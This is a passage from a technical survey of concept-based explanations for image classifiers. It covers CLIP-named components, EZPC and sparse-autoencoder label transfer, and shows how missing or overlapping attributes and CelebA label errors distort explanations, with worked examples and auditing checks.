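ZOOM's charts plot normalised sensitivities, so the tallest bar shows which listed attribute is most influential, but not how influential it is. An auditor who wants to know whether gender matters at all needs the unnormalised values of *h*. Since *h* ignores sign, the auditor also has to look at the edited faces to see in which direction the attribute shifts the decision.

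### Fixing the names before finding the components

Akash and colleagues use CLIP to name the components of a classifier's activations. In their method, language-anchored decomposition, a language model generates 25 visual concepts per class, such as "maple neck" for an electric guitar. The method then locates each concept in a picture by drawing a small red circle at different places, typically on a 7 by 7 grid, and measuring how well each marked picture matches the phrase.

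These similarities form a matrix *S*, with a row for each place and a column for each concept. The classifier's activations at the same places form a matrix *A*. The method keeps *S* fixed and looks for the non-negative matrix *W* that minimises

½‖*A* − *SW*<sup>T</sup>‖².

This *W* is unrelated to the affine map. Each column of *W* gives the activity associated with one concept. If a place scores 0.3 for "maple neck" and 0.1 for "tuning pegs", its predicted activity is 0.3 times the first column plus 0.1 times the second. For a new picture, the method keeps *W* fixed and uses the activations to work out how much of each concept is present.

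When Akash and colleagues let the algorithm learn *S* as well, which removes the names, the score for deleting the top concepts fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language helps the method find components the classifier uses. But FACE, which did better on this test, has unnamed factors and fits them to the classifier's outputs instead. So language helps this algorithm, but a method can do well on the test without it.

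On photographs of the retina, the language-anchored method outperformed FACE, 0.954 to 0.863. For these images it used BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, and phrases such as "drusen-like structures". The researchers suggest that it did well because eye diseases leave small, local signs.

These tests show that removing a component affects the prediction, but not that the component has the right name. For a new picture, the method computes the amount of each component from the classifier's activations alone, so a component that CLIP first located as "maple neck" could respond to anything that produces similar activations. Fitting the method with phrases from an unrelated class would be a useful control. If the scores stayed high, there would be little reason to trust the names.

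### Explaining CLIP's own predictions

When CLIP itself is the classifier, no map to another network is necessary. EZPC, which Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) present in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, splits CLIP's score for a class into contributions from thousands of concepts. It uses a matrix *A* with one column per concept, which starts out as the text vectors of the concepts. If *v* is the image's vector and *t* the class name's, their concept scores are *vA* and *tA*, and the class score is

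(*vA*)·(*tA*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*vA*)<sub>*j*</sub>(*tA*)<sub>*j*</sub>.

Each term in the sum is one concept's contribution, which is large when both the image and the class name match the concept. Training adjusts *A* to keep its columns close to the original text vectors and the predictions close to CLIP's, with *λ* weighting the second aim.

On 100 ImageNet classes, the harmonic mean of accuracy on training classes and new classes was 68.2% for EZPC and 69.3% for CLIP. The gap was wider on all 1,000 classes, where EZPC scored 48.1% and CLIP scored 53.0%. SpLiCE, which rebuilds each image's vector from a few concept vectors, scored 38.9% and 30.0% on the same two tests and took 339 milliseconds per image, compared with about 6 for EZPC.

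In EZPC, the contributions add up to the method's own class score, *vAA*<sup>T</sup>*t*, so Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction. CLIP's score is *v*·*t*, and the two scores agree for all vectors only if *AA*<sup>T</sup> is the identity matrix. On 1,000 classes, EZPC therefore sometimes explains a decision that CLIP didn't make.

Matching CLIP's predictions doesn't determine the contributions either. If we replace *A* with *AR*, where *R* is any rotation of the concept scores, then (*AR*)(*AR*)<sup>T</sup> = *AA*<sup>T</sup>, so every class score stays the same while the contributions can change completely. Only the term that keeps each column near its text vector links it to its name. This explains why unrelated concepts appeared among the top contributions when the researchers raised *λ* from 1 to 100, even though accuracy rose from 68.2% to 69.2%.

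Even at the recommended settings, some explanations describe the class more than the picture. For a photograph of the sea, the top concepts included "a hammock" and "a paddleboard", neither of which was visible. For the cardinal, a red bird, they included "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. Ozdemir and colleagues suggest noise in CLIP's vectors or gaps in the concept list as possible causes. An auditor who reads only the list could think CLIP had detected a hammock in the photograph.

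### Borrowing names from a language model

Sparse autoencoders trained on images have units that someone must name afterwards. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by reusing a sparse autoencoder whose units already have names. They work with models that answer questions about pictures. In these models, a linear map called a projector turns the output of an image encoder into vectors that a language model can process. The researchers train the projector with an extra penalty,

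‖SAE(*e*) − *e*‖²,

where *e* is the language model's vector for a patch of the image and SAE(*e*) is its reconstruction by an autoencoder trained only on text. The penalty pushes image patches towards vectors that the text units can describe. If the unit labelled "dog" then becomes active, its label serves as the attribute.

With the penalty, the labels of the most active units matched something in the picture more than three times as often on average, as judged by a language model. The researchers also subtracted or added a unit's direction at selected patches, to stop the model from detecting an object or make it detect a different one. They report that this worked 35% better for removing objects and 47% better for replacing them than the best methods that use only image features.

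The choice of image encoder strongly affected where the units responded. With a small language model, the patch that most activated an object's unit lay inside that object's bounding box in 92.7% of cases for DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, but in only 20.1% for CLIP. A "cat" unit could thus respond to a patch of background. CLIP learns to match whole images with whole sentences, which requires little information about which patch contains the cat. The language-anchored method is less prone to this problem because it marks each place with a circle and encodes the whole image again.

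The names apply to the model with the retrained projector, which may behave differently from the original. In the smallest model tested, the penalty slightly lowered performance on most benchmarks. A plain image classifier contains no language model, so this approach can explain one only after its encoder is attached to a language model.

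## How the choice of attributes and errors in the labels change an explanation

Someone has to choose the attributes, whether people label examples or CLIP scores a typed phrase. An explanation can give weight only to the chosen attributes, and it is accurate only if the labels match the attributes' names. It may still look sensible when an important attribute is missing or the labels are wrong.

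### When the cause is missing from the list

Suppose a classifier's score depends on grey hair and ignores age:

score = 2 × "grey hair" + 0 × "young".

Both attributes are standardised, so each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation is −0.8, because people with grey hair are usually older. If the list contains only "young", linear regression gives it the coefficient

0 + 2 × (−0.8) = −1.6.

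The 0 is the effect of "young" itself, and the −1.6 is the effect of grey hair that "young" picks up. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier marks young people down. With both attributes on the list, the coefficients take their correct values of 2 for grey hair and 0 for "young".

A missing attribute can also hide a real effect. If the score were 2 × "grey hair" + 1.6 × "young", a regression on "young" alone would give it a coefficient of 1.6 − 1.6 = 0. Collecting more photographs would not help in either case, because the coefficient is already a correct estimate of how the score varies with youth when hair colour varies too.

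Methods that use directions have the same problem, because projection removes only the attributes someone has listed.

An organisation could exploit this. Suppose its classifier's score is 2 × "Male", and the organisation leaves "Male" off the list but includes lipstick. With the correlation of −0.79 that Park and He report for CelebA, lipstick gets a coefficient of −1.58. The explanation then shows the score depending on make-up, even though every number in it is correctly calculated. An auditor should therefore choose the list, or at least insist that the organisation settle it before anyone sees the results.

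### When attributes overlap

Adding more attributes reduces the risk of missing one, but attributes that overlap too much make the coefficients unreliable. Suppose "grey hair" and "young" had a correlation of −0.99. Their sum would be close to zero for nearly every face, so adding it to the surrogate would hardly change the predictions. The coefficients (2, 0), (1, −1) and (3, 1) would therefore fit almost equally well. The second and third pairs give scores that differ from the first by only 0.5% of its variance, yet "young" counts against the class in the second pair and towards it in the third. Slight differences in the sample could determine which pair the user sees.

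Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, found a similar change of sign in CelebA. They built a concept bottleneck that predicts whether a face is labelled "Male" from the other 39 attributes. Its last step adds up one learned curve per attribute,

score = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*a*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *f*<sub>39</sub>(*a*<sub>39</sub>).

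In one trained model, the curves for "No Beard" and "Wearing Lipstick" rose, so both attributes made "male" more likely. They were the third and fourth most important attributes. The researchers then constrained 12 of the curves to be monotone, so each could only rise or only fall. "No Beard", "Heavy Makeup" and "Wearing Lipstick" now had to count against "male". Average accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98.4%.

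The table gives each attribute's contribution to the score for two faces, with positive numbers favouring "male".

| Face | Constraint | Heavy Makeup | No Beard | Wearing Lipstick | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | No | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.093 | Male |
| Woman | Yes | −0.080 | −0.161 | −0.106 | Female |
| Man | No | 0.036 | 0.104 | 0.095 | Male |
| Man | Yes | −0.081 | −0.183 | −0.106 | Female |

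The constraint corrected the woman's classification but made the network misclassify the man. Park and colleagues consider the man's misclassification easier to understand because he has no beard. But lipstick contributed the same amount for both faces, so the network had probably given him a high lipstick score too.

Park and colleagues don't explain the odd signs. Overlap between attributes is a likely cause, since CelebA also has labels for goatees, moustaches, sideburns and stubble. With those in the model, "No Beard" adds little, and its sign can be positive or negative. Leakage may also have contributed. The bottleneck reached 98.5% when its two steps were trained together, but only 92.9% when the attribute predictor stayed fixed. The jointly trained "lipstick" score may therefore contain information about gender that is unrelated to lipstick.

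According to the paper's appendix, the constraint also forced "Wearing Necktie" to count against "male", the opposite of what most people would expect. If this isn't a misprint, it is further evidence that high accuracy doesn't guarantee sensible curves.

A monotone constraint is reasonable in a new classifier, which uses the constrained curves to make its predictions, but risky in a surrogate for an existing classifier. If lipstick made the existing classifier more likely to predict "man", the constraint would hide the behaviour an auditor needs to find.

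### How consistently people label faces

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) checked whether CelebA's labels match their names. Two people independently labelled all 40 attributes in 1,000 random photographs cropped to the face. They agreed on at least 95% of the photographs for only 12 attributes, and on 85% or fewer for 20.

The researchers also checked the labels that come with CelebA. They found 5,068 pairs of photographs that were copies of the same picture of a face, perhaps with different brightness or editing, and counted how often the labels within a pair contradicted each other. They also estimated error rates for the 12 attributes that people could label consistently, by having two people relabel at least 500 photographs with each original label value and settle their disagreements. The table shows some of the results.

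| Attribute | Disagreements in 1,000 photographs | Contradictions in 5,068 pairs | Wrong "yes" labels | Wrong "no" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 17 | 178 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| Bald | 18 | 25 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| No Beard | 34 | 119 | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Blurry | 118 | 154 | – | – |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | – | – |
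| Young | 169 | 190 | – | – |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | – | – |
| Oval Face | 466 | 535 | – | – |
| High Cheekbones | 512 | 343 | – | – |

All three disagreements about eyeglasses involved glasses pushed up onto the head. For "High Cheekbones" and "Oval Face", the two people did about as well as random guessing.

Yet CelebA's own labels for high cheekbones contradict each other in only 7% of the pairs. The labelling company may have applied a fairly consistent rule that the two new labellers didn't share. If the rule was related to smiling, that would explain why CEM-MAF produced a smile when it "added high cheekbones". A network can learn such a label accurately, but an explanation based on it will still mislead anyone who takes the label's name literally.

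People can also agree on an attribute that CelebA labels badly. The two labellers disagreed about "No Beard" for only 34 photographs, but 39.2% of the faces CelebA marks as bearded had no beard according to the corrected labels. Wu and colleagues suggest that short facial hair is ambiguous. For necklaces, 55.8% of the "yes" labels were wrong, perhaps because the original labellers saw the whole photograph and the necklace lay outside the crop. If so, an annotator trained on the cropped faces would have to predict necklaces missing from the image, and would learn what kind of person tends to wear one.

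The 88% agreement on "Blurry" is low for an attribute that CelebA marks in only about 3% of the faces in the duplicate pairs. For the two labellers to disagree on 118 photographs out of 1,000, at least one of them must have marked 59 or more as blurry, or about 6%. Vlassopoulos and colleagues relied on CelebA's version of this label when they found that blur affects the classifier of smiling women. The contradictions between duplicates are weaker evidence of error, because compression can make one copy blurrier than the other.

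Other audits also found many errors. *MAAD-Face* (2020) compared CelebA's labels with human judgements and put their accuracy at 85%, but treats its figures as rough indicators. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels, and that labels for several attributes are too inconsistent for reliable prediction. Even a low error rate could affect a third of the images, because each has 40 labels and independent errors in just 1% of labels would be enough. Wu and colleagues' error rates imply that "Mouth Slightly Open" alone is wrong for about 12% of images.

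Attributes that seem objective do not always have the most reliable labels. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classifies "Blurry", "Smiling" and "Bangs" as objective and "Mouth Slightly Open" as semi-subjective, but the two labellers agreed far more often about "Mouth Slightly Open" than about any of the other three. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) uses a different classification, which mostly matches the agreement rates. It treats "No Beard" and "Mouth Slightly Open" as subjective because CelebA's labels for them contain so many errors.

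The attribute "Attractive" may have no correct label. Park and He treat the label as the labellers' subjective judgement, shaped by social conventions. An explanation of a classifier trained on it therefore describes how the classifier imitates those judgements.

### How label errors reach the explanation

Wu and colleagues corrected the labels for "Mouth Slightly Open" to see how the errors affected training. They checked about 61,000 photographs by hand, including the whole test set, and used agreement among several classifiers to help with the rest. Four networks trained on the original labels were about 94% accurate when tested on those labels, but between 85% and 86% accurate when tested on the corrected ones. Networks trained and tested on corrected labels reached 95%.

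Part of that drop may come from a change in definition. The corrected labels mark 63% of mouths as open, compared with 48% originally, but correcting errors at the estimated rates would give about 58%. The corrected labels use a more detailed definition that counts a mouth as open if it holds a straw or cigarette, for example. Still, average heat maps for one of the networks support the corrections. They highlight the mouth when the network was trained on the corrected labels, but show no clear focus there when it was trained on the original ones.

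How the errors affect an attribute direction depends on which faces have them. Suppose half of all people smile, half have an open mouth, and the two are independent. The labellers mark every open mouth on a smiling face but miss half of those on unsmiling faces. A fifth of the "closed" labels are then wrong, close to the 20.9% in CelebA. A linear regression of the labels on the true attributes gives

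label = constant + 0.75 × "open mouth" + 0.25 × "smile".

An annotator trained on these labels will therefore respond partly to smiling. If open mouths and smiles have perpendicular directions of equal length in latent space, the cosine between the annotator's direction and the smile direction is 0.32. A classifier that uses only smiles will then appear about a third as sensitive to "open mouth" as to smiling. If the labellers instead missed a random quarter of all open mouths, the same share of "closed" labels would be wrong, but the coefficient for smiling would be zero. More labelled images can compensate for random errors, which mostly make the annotator noisier, but not for systematic errors that recur in the new labels.

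The errors in CelebA's labels seem to be systematic. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports that errors in "Mouth Slightly Open" are correlated with "Smiling", "Blurry" and "High Cheekbones". Letting the label errors in its model depend on these three attributes brought the model's predictions closer to the corrected labels. This makes the influence of open mouths on the smiling-women classifier harder to interpret, because CelebA's labels for open mouths may depend on smiling and blur.

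Label errors can also cause the missing-attribute problem when the right attribute is on the list. Suppose the list includes "grey hair" and "young", which have a correlation of −0.8. With accurate labels, the classifier that uses only grey hair gets coefficients of 2 for "grey hair" and 0 for "young". If the measured grey-hair score has a correlation of 0.8 with real grey hair, and its errors are random, the coefficients become 0.98 and −0.98, so the attribute the classifier ignores gets as much weight as the one it uses. Random mistakes in just 10% of yes-or-no labels reduce the correlation to 0.8 for an attribute that half the people have.

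Concept bottlenecks are especially vulnerable to label errors because they compute every prediction from the attribute scores. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) finds that even moderate label noise makes them less accurate and harder to interpret, and makes user corrections less effective.

### When different labelled images give different explanations

Even accurate labels can produce different explanations if they come from different image collections. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same classifier of 365 scene types. They first fitted a logistic regression that predicted the classifier's output from the human labels, with a penalty that favoured using few labels.

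| Scene | Top attributes with ADE20k | Top attributes with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Corn field | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |

The classifier was the same in both columns. Some differences arise because the datasets label different things, so one list may not include the cause. Others arise because the photographs differ. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but 0.5% of ADE20k's, so a regression on Pascal is far more likely to connect dogs with outdoor scenes.

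For each of 32 attributes, Ramaswamy and colleagues also learned one concept activation vector from each dataset. The vectors classified the attributes well, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the two vectors for the same attribute had an average cosine of about 0.08. This low cosine may exaggerate the disagreement, because predictive weights also depend on the distractors in each dataset. Comparing mean differences would be a useful check.

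They recommend labelled images that resemble the classifier's training data. This is sensible, but such images will also reproduce the correlations in that data, such as the one between beards and gender.

### Attributes that are harder to recognise than the class

An explanation that a scene is a bathroom because it contains a toilet suggests that the classifier recognises toilets first. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore compared how well linear models recognised the attributes with how well the classifier recognised the scenes. They used normalised average precision, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones and adjusts for how common the positive ones are. The median score was 7.6% for the attributes and 37.5% for the scenes. The score for bathrooms was 43.3%, while toilets scored 39.9%, showers 18.8% and bathtubs 11.1%.

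Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a correct explanation must use only attributes that are easier to learn than the class. This seems too strict. A classifier that takes the majority vote of nine independent clues, each right 70% of the time, will be right 90% of the time, so the class is easier to recognise than any of the clues used to predict it. Their comparison is also uneven, because the scene classifier was an entire network trained for its task, while the attribute models were linear models on top of a network trained for a different task.

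If an annotator can barely recognise an attribute, its latent direction probably also captures other properties, so the user has little reason to trust the name. This is a good reason to be careful with "Oval Face" and "Big Lips" in CelebA, even if a classifier does use face shape.

### How many attributes people can use

A long list is less likely to omit an important attribute but is harder to read. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online, who each saw ten photographs. Participants given attribute-based explanations marked which attributes were present, and the interface used their answers to calculate scores for four possible classes. These participants then guessed which class the classifier had predicted. Another group saw example images of each class instead.

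| Explanation | Attributes correctly found | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attributes | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 attributes | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 attributes | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People missed more than a quarter of the attributes present, even with only eight to check. Longer lists took more time and led to more omissions, but barely reduced the accuracy of the guesses. The attribute-based explanations were only slightly better than the example images, and results varied greatly between participants.

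The researchers then showed participants how the share of predictions an explanation gets right rises with the number of attributes, and asked which length they preferred. Eight attributes were chosen by 28%, 16 by 33%, 32 by 21% and 64 by 6%. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. They base that exact number mainly on these preferences, since participants did no worse on the guessing test with up to 32 attributes, and the test didn't include more. Most participants had little experience with machine learning, and the researchers note that developers might accept longer explanations.

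This test measured whether people could predict the classifier's output, whereas CEM-MAF's user study asked them to rate usefulness. But the test included only photographs for which the explanation, calculated from the correct labels, matched the classifier's prediction. In practice, users would also see photographs for which the two differ.

A method can fit more attributes than it shows. It could fit all 40 CelebA attributes and display only the eight largest coefficients, which would still be adjusted for the other 32. Fitting only eight attributes could change the coefficients, as it did for "young". Overlap between attributes can still make the larger fit unstable, so the user should also see how much each coefficient varies when the method repeats the fit on different samples.

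### Users who edit the explanation

*Editable XAI* (2026) lets users change the attributes and the rule themselves. Fourteen people used a simple editor to choose attributes from a list and combine them into a rule. Their task was to make the rule more accurate while still understanding and agreeing with it. They then tried to predict the decisions of an AI model trained using their rules.

The study was meant to find out what people need from such an editor, so it provides little evidence that editing improves their understanding. An edited rule can explain a new model that developers train to follow it, but if the classifier stays the same, a user who deletes "Male" because gender should not matter has only made the explanation less accurate. An editor for audits should therefore show how closely the rule matches the existing classifier after every change.

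### Detecting missing attributes and bad labels

One safeguard is to report how much of the score's variance the attributes leave unexplained. If "young" is used in place of grey hair and the two have a correlation of −0.8, "young" explains 64% of the variance, and the missing 36% is a warning. At a correlation of −0.99, "young" explains 98%, so the warning almost disappears even though "young" is still the wrong attribute. The safeguard also works only if the samples vary in the unlisted attributes, as they do for the "unlabelled" bar of de Mijolla and colleagues but not in DBA-ATT.

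Comparing explanations that use different lists of attributes can identify a missing attribute. If adding "grey hair" changes the coefficient of "young" from −1.6 to 0, the first explanation was misleading. A user could start with the attributes that matter to the audit, add plausible alternatives one at a time, and report every result. This works only if the user thinks of the missing attribute and has good labels for it. With the noisy grey-hair labels in the earlier example, the coefficient of "young" moves only to −0.98, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that age still matters. Coefficients can also change between lists for no important reason when attributes overlap strongly.

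The most direct test is to change one attribute in the image and run the classifier again. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest generating such images to separate causes from correlations. In the grey-hair example, the score would change if the hair were made grey, but not if the face were made older and the hair stayed the same.

To test whether a network detects an attribute, the edit has to be made in the image itself. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which creates artificial test data for concept bottlenecks, distinguishes correcting a predicted attribute from editing the input to add or remove that attribute. If a bottleneck wrongly detects dots on clear skin, correcting the score to zero shows how the last step uses the score. Adding dots to the image also tests whether the network detects them.

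Edited images can share the faults of the labels. An image-editing model trained on CelebA's labels for open mouths may add a slight smile whenever it opens a mouth, and the change in the classifier's output will then seem to confirm the faulty explanation. People should therefore compare the images before and after editing, as they did for Klotz and colleagues' edited pairs, or photograph the same person with an open and a closed mouth.

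Checking a random sample of the labels directly takes less work than correcting the whole dataset. If a fifth of the labels with a given value are wrong, a sample of 500 estimates that error rate with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Sampling 500 labels for each of the two values of the nine attributes in the DBA-ATT experiment would require 9,000 yes-or-no judgements from one person. Comparing these with a second person's judgements would test whether people can label each attribute consistently.
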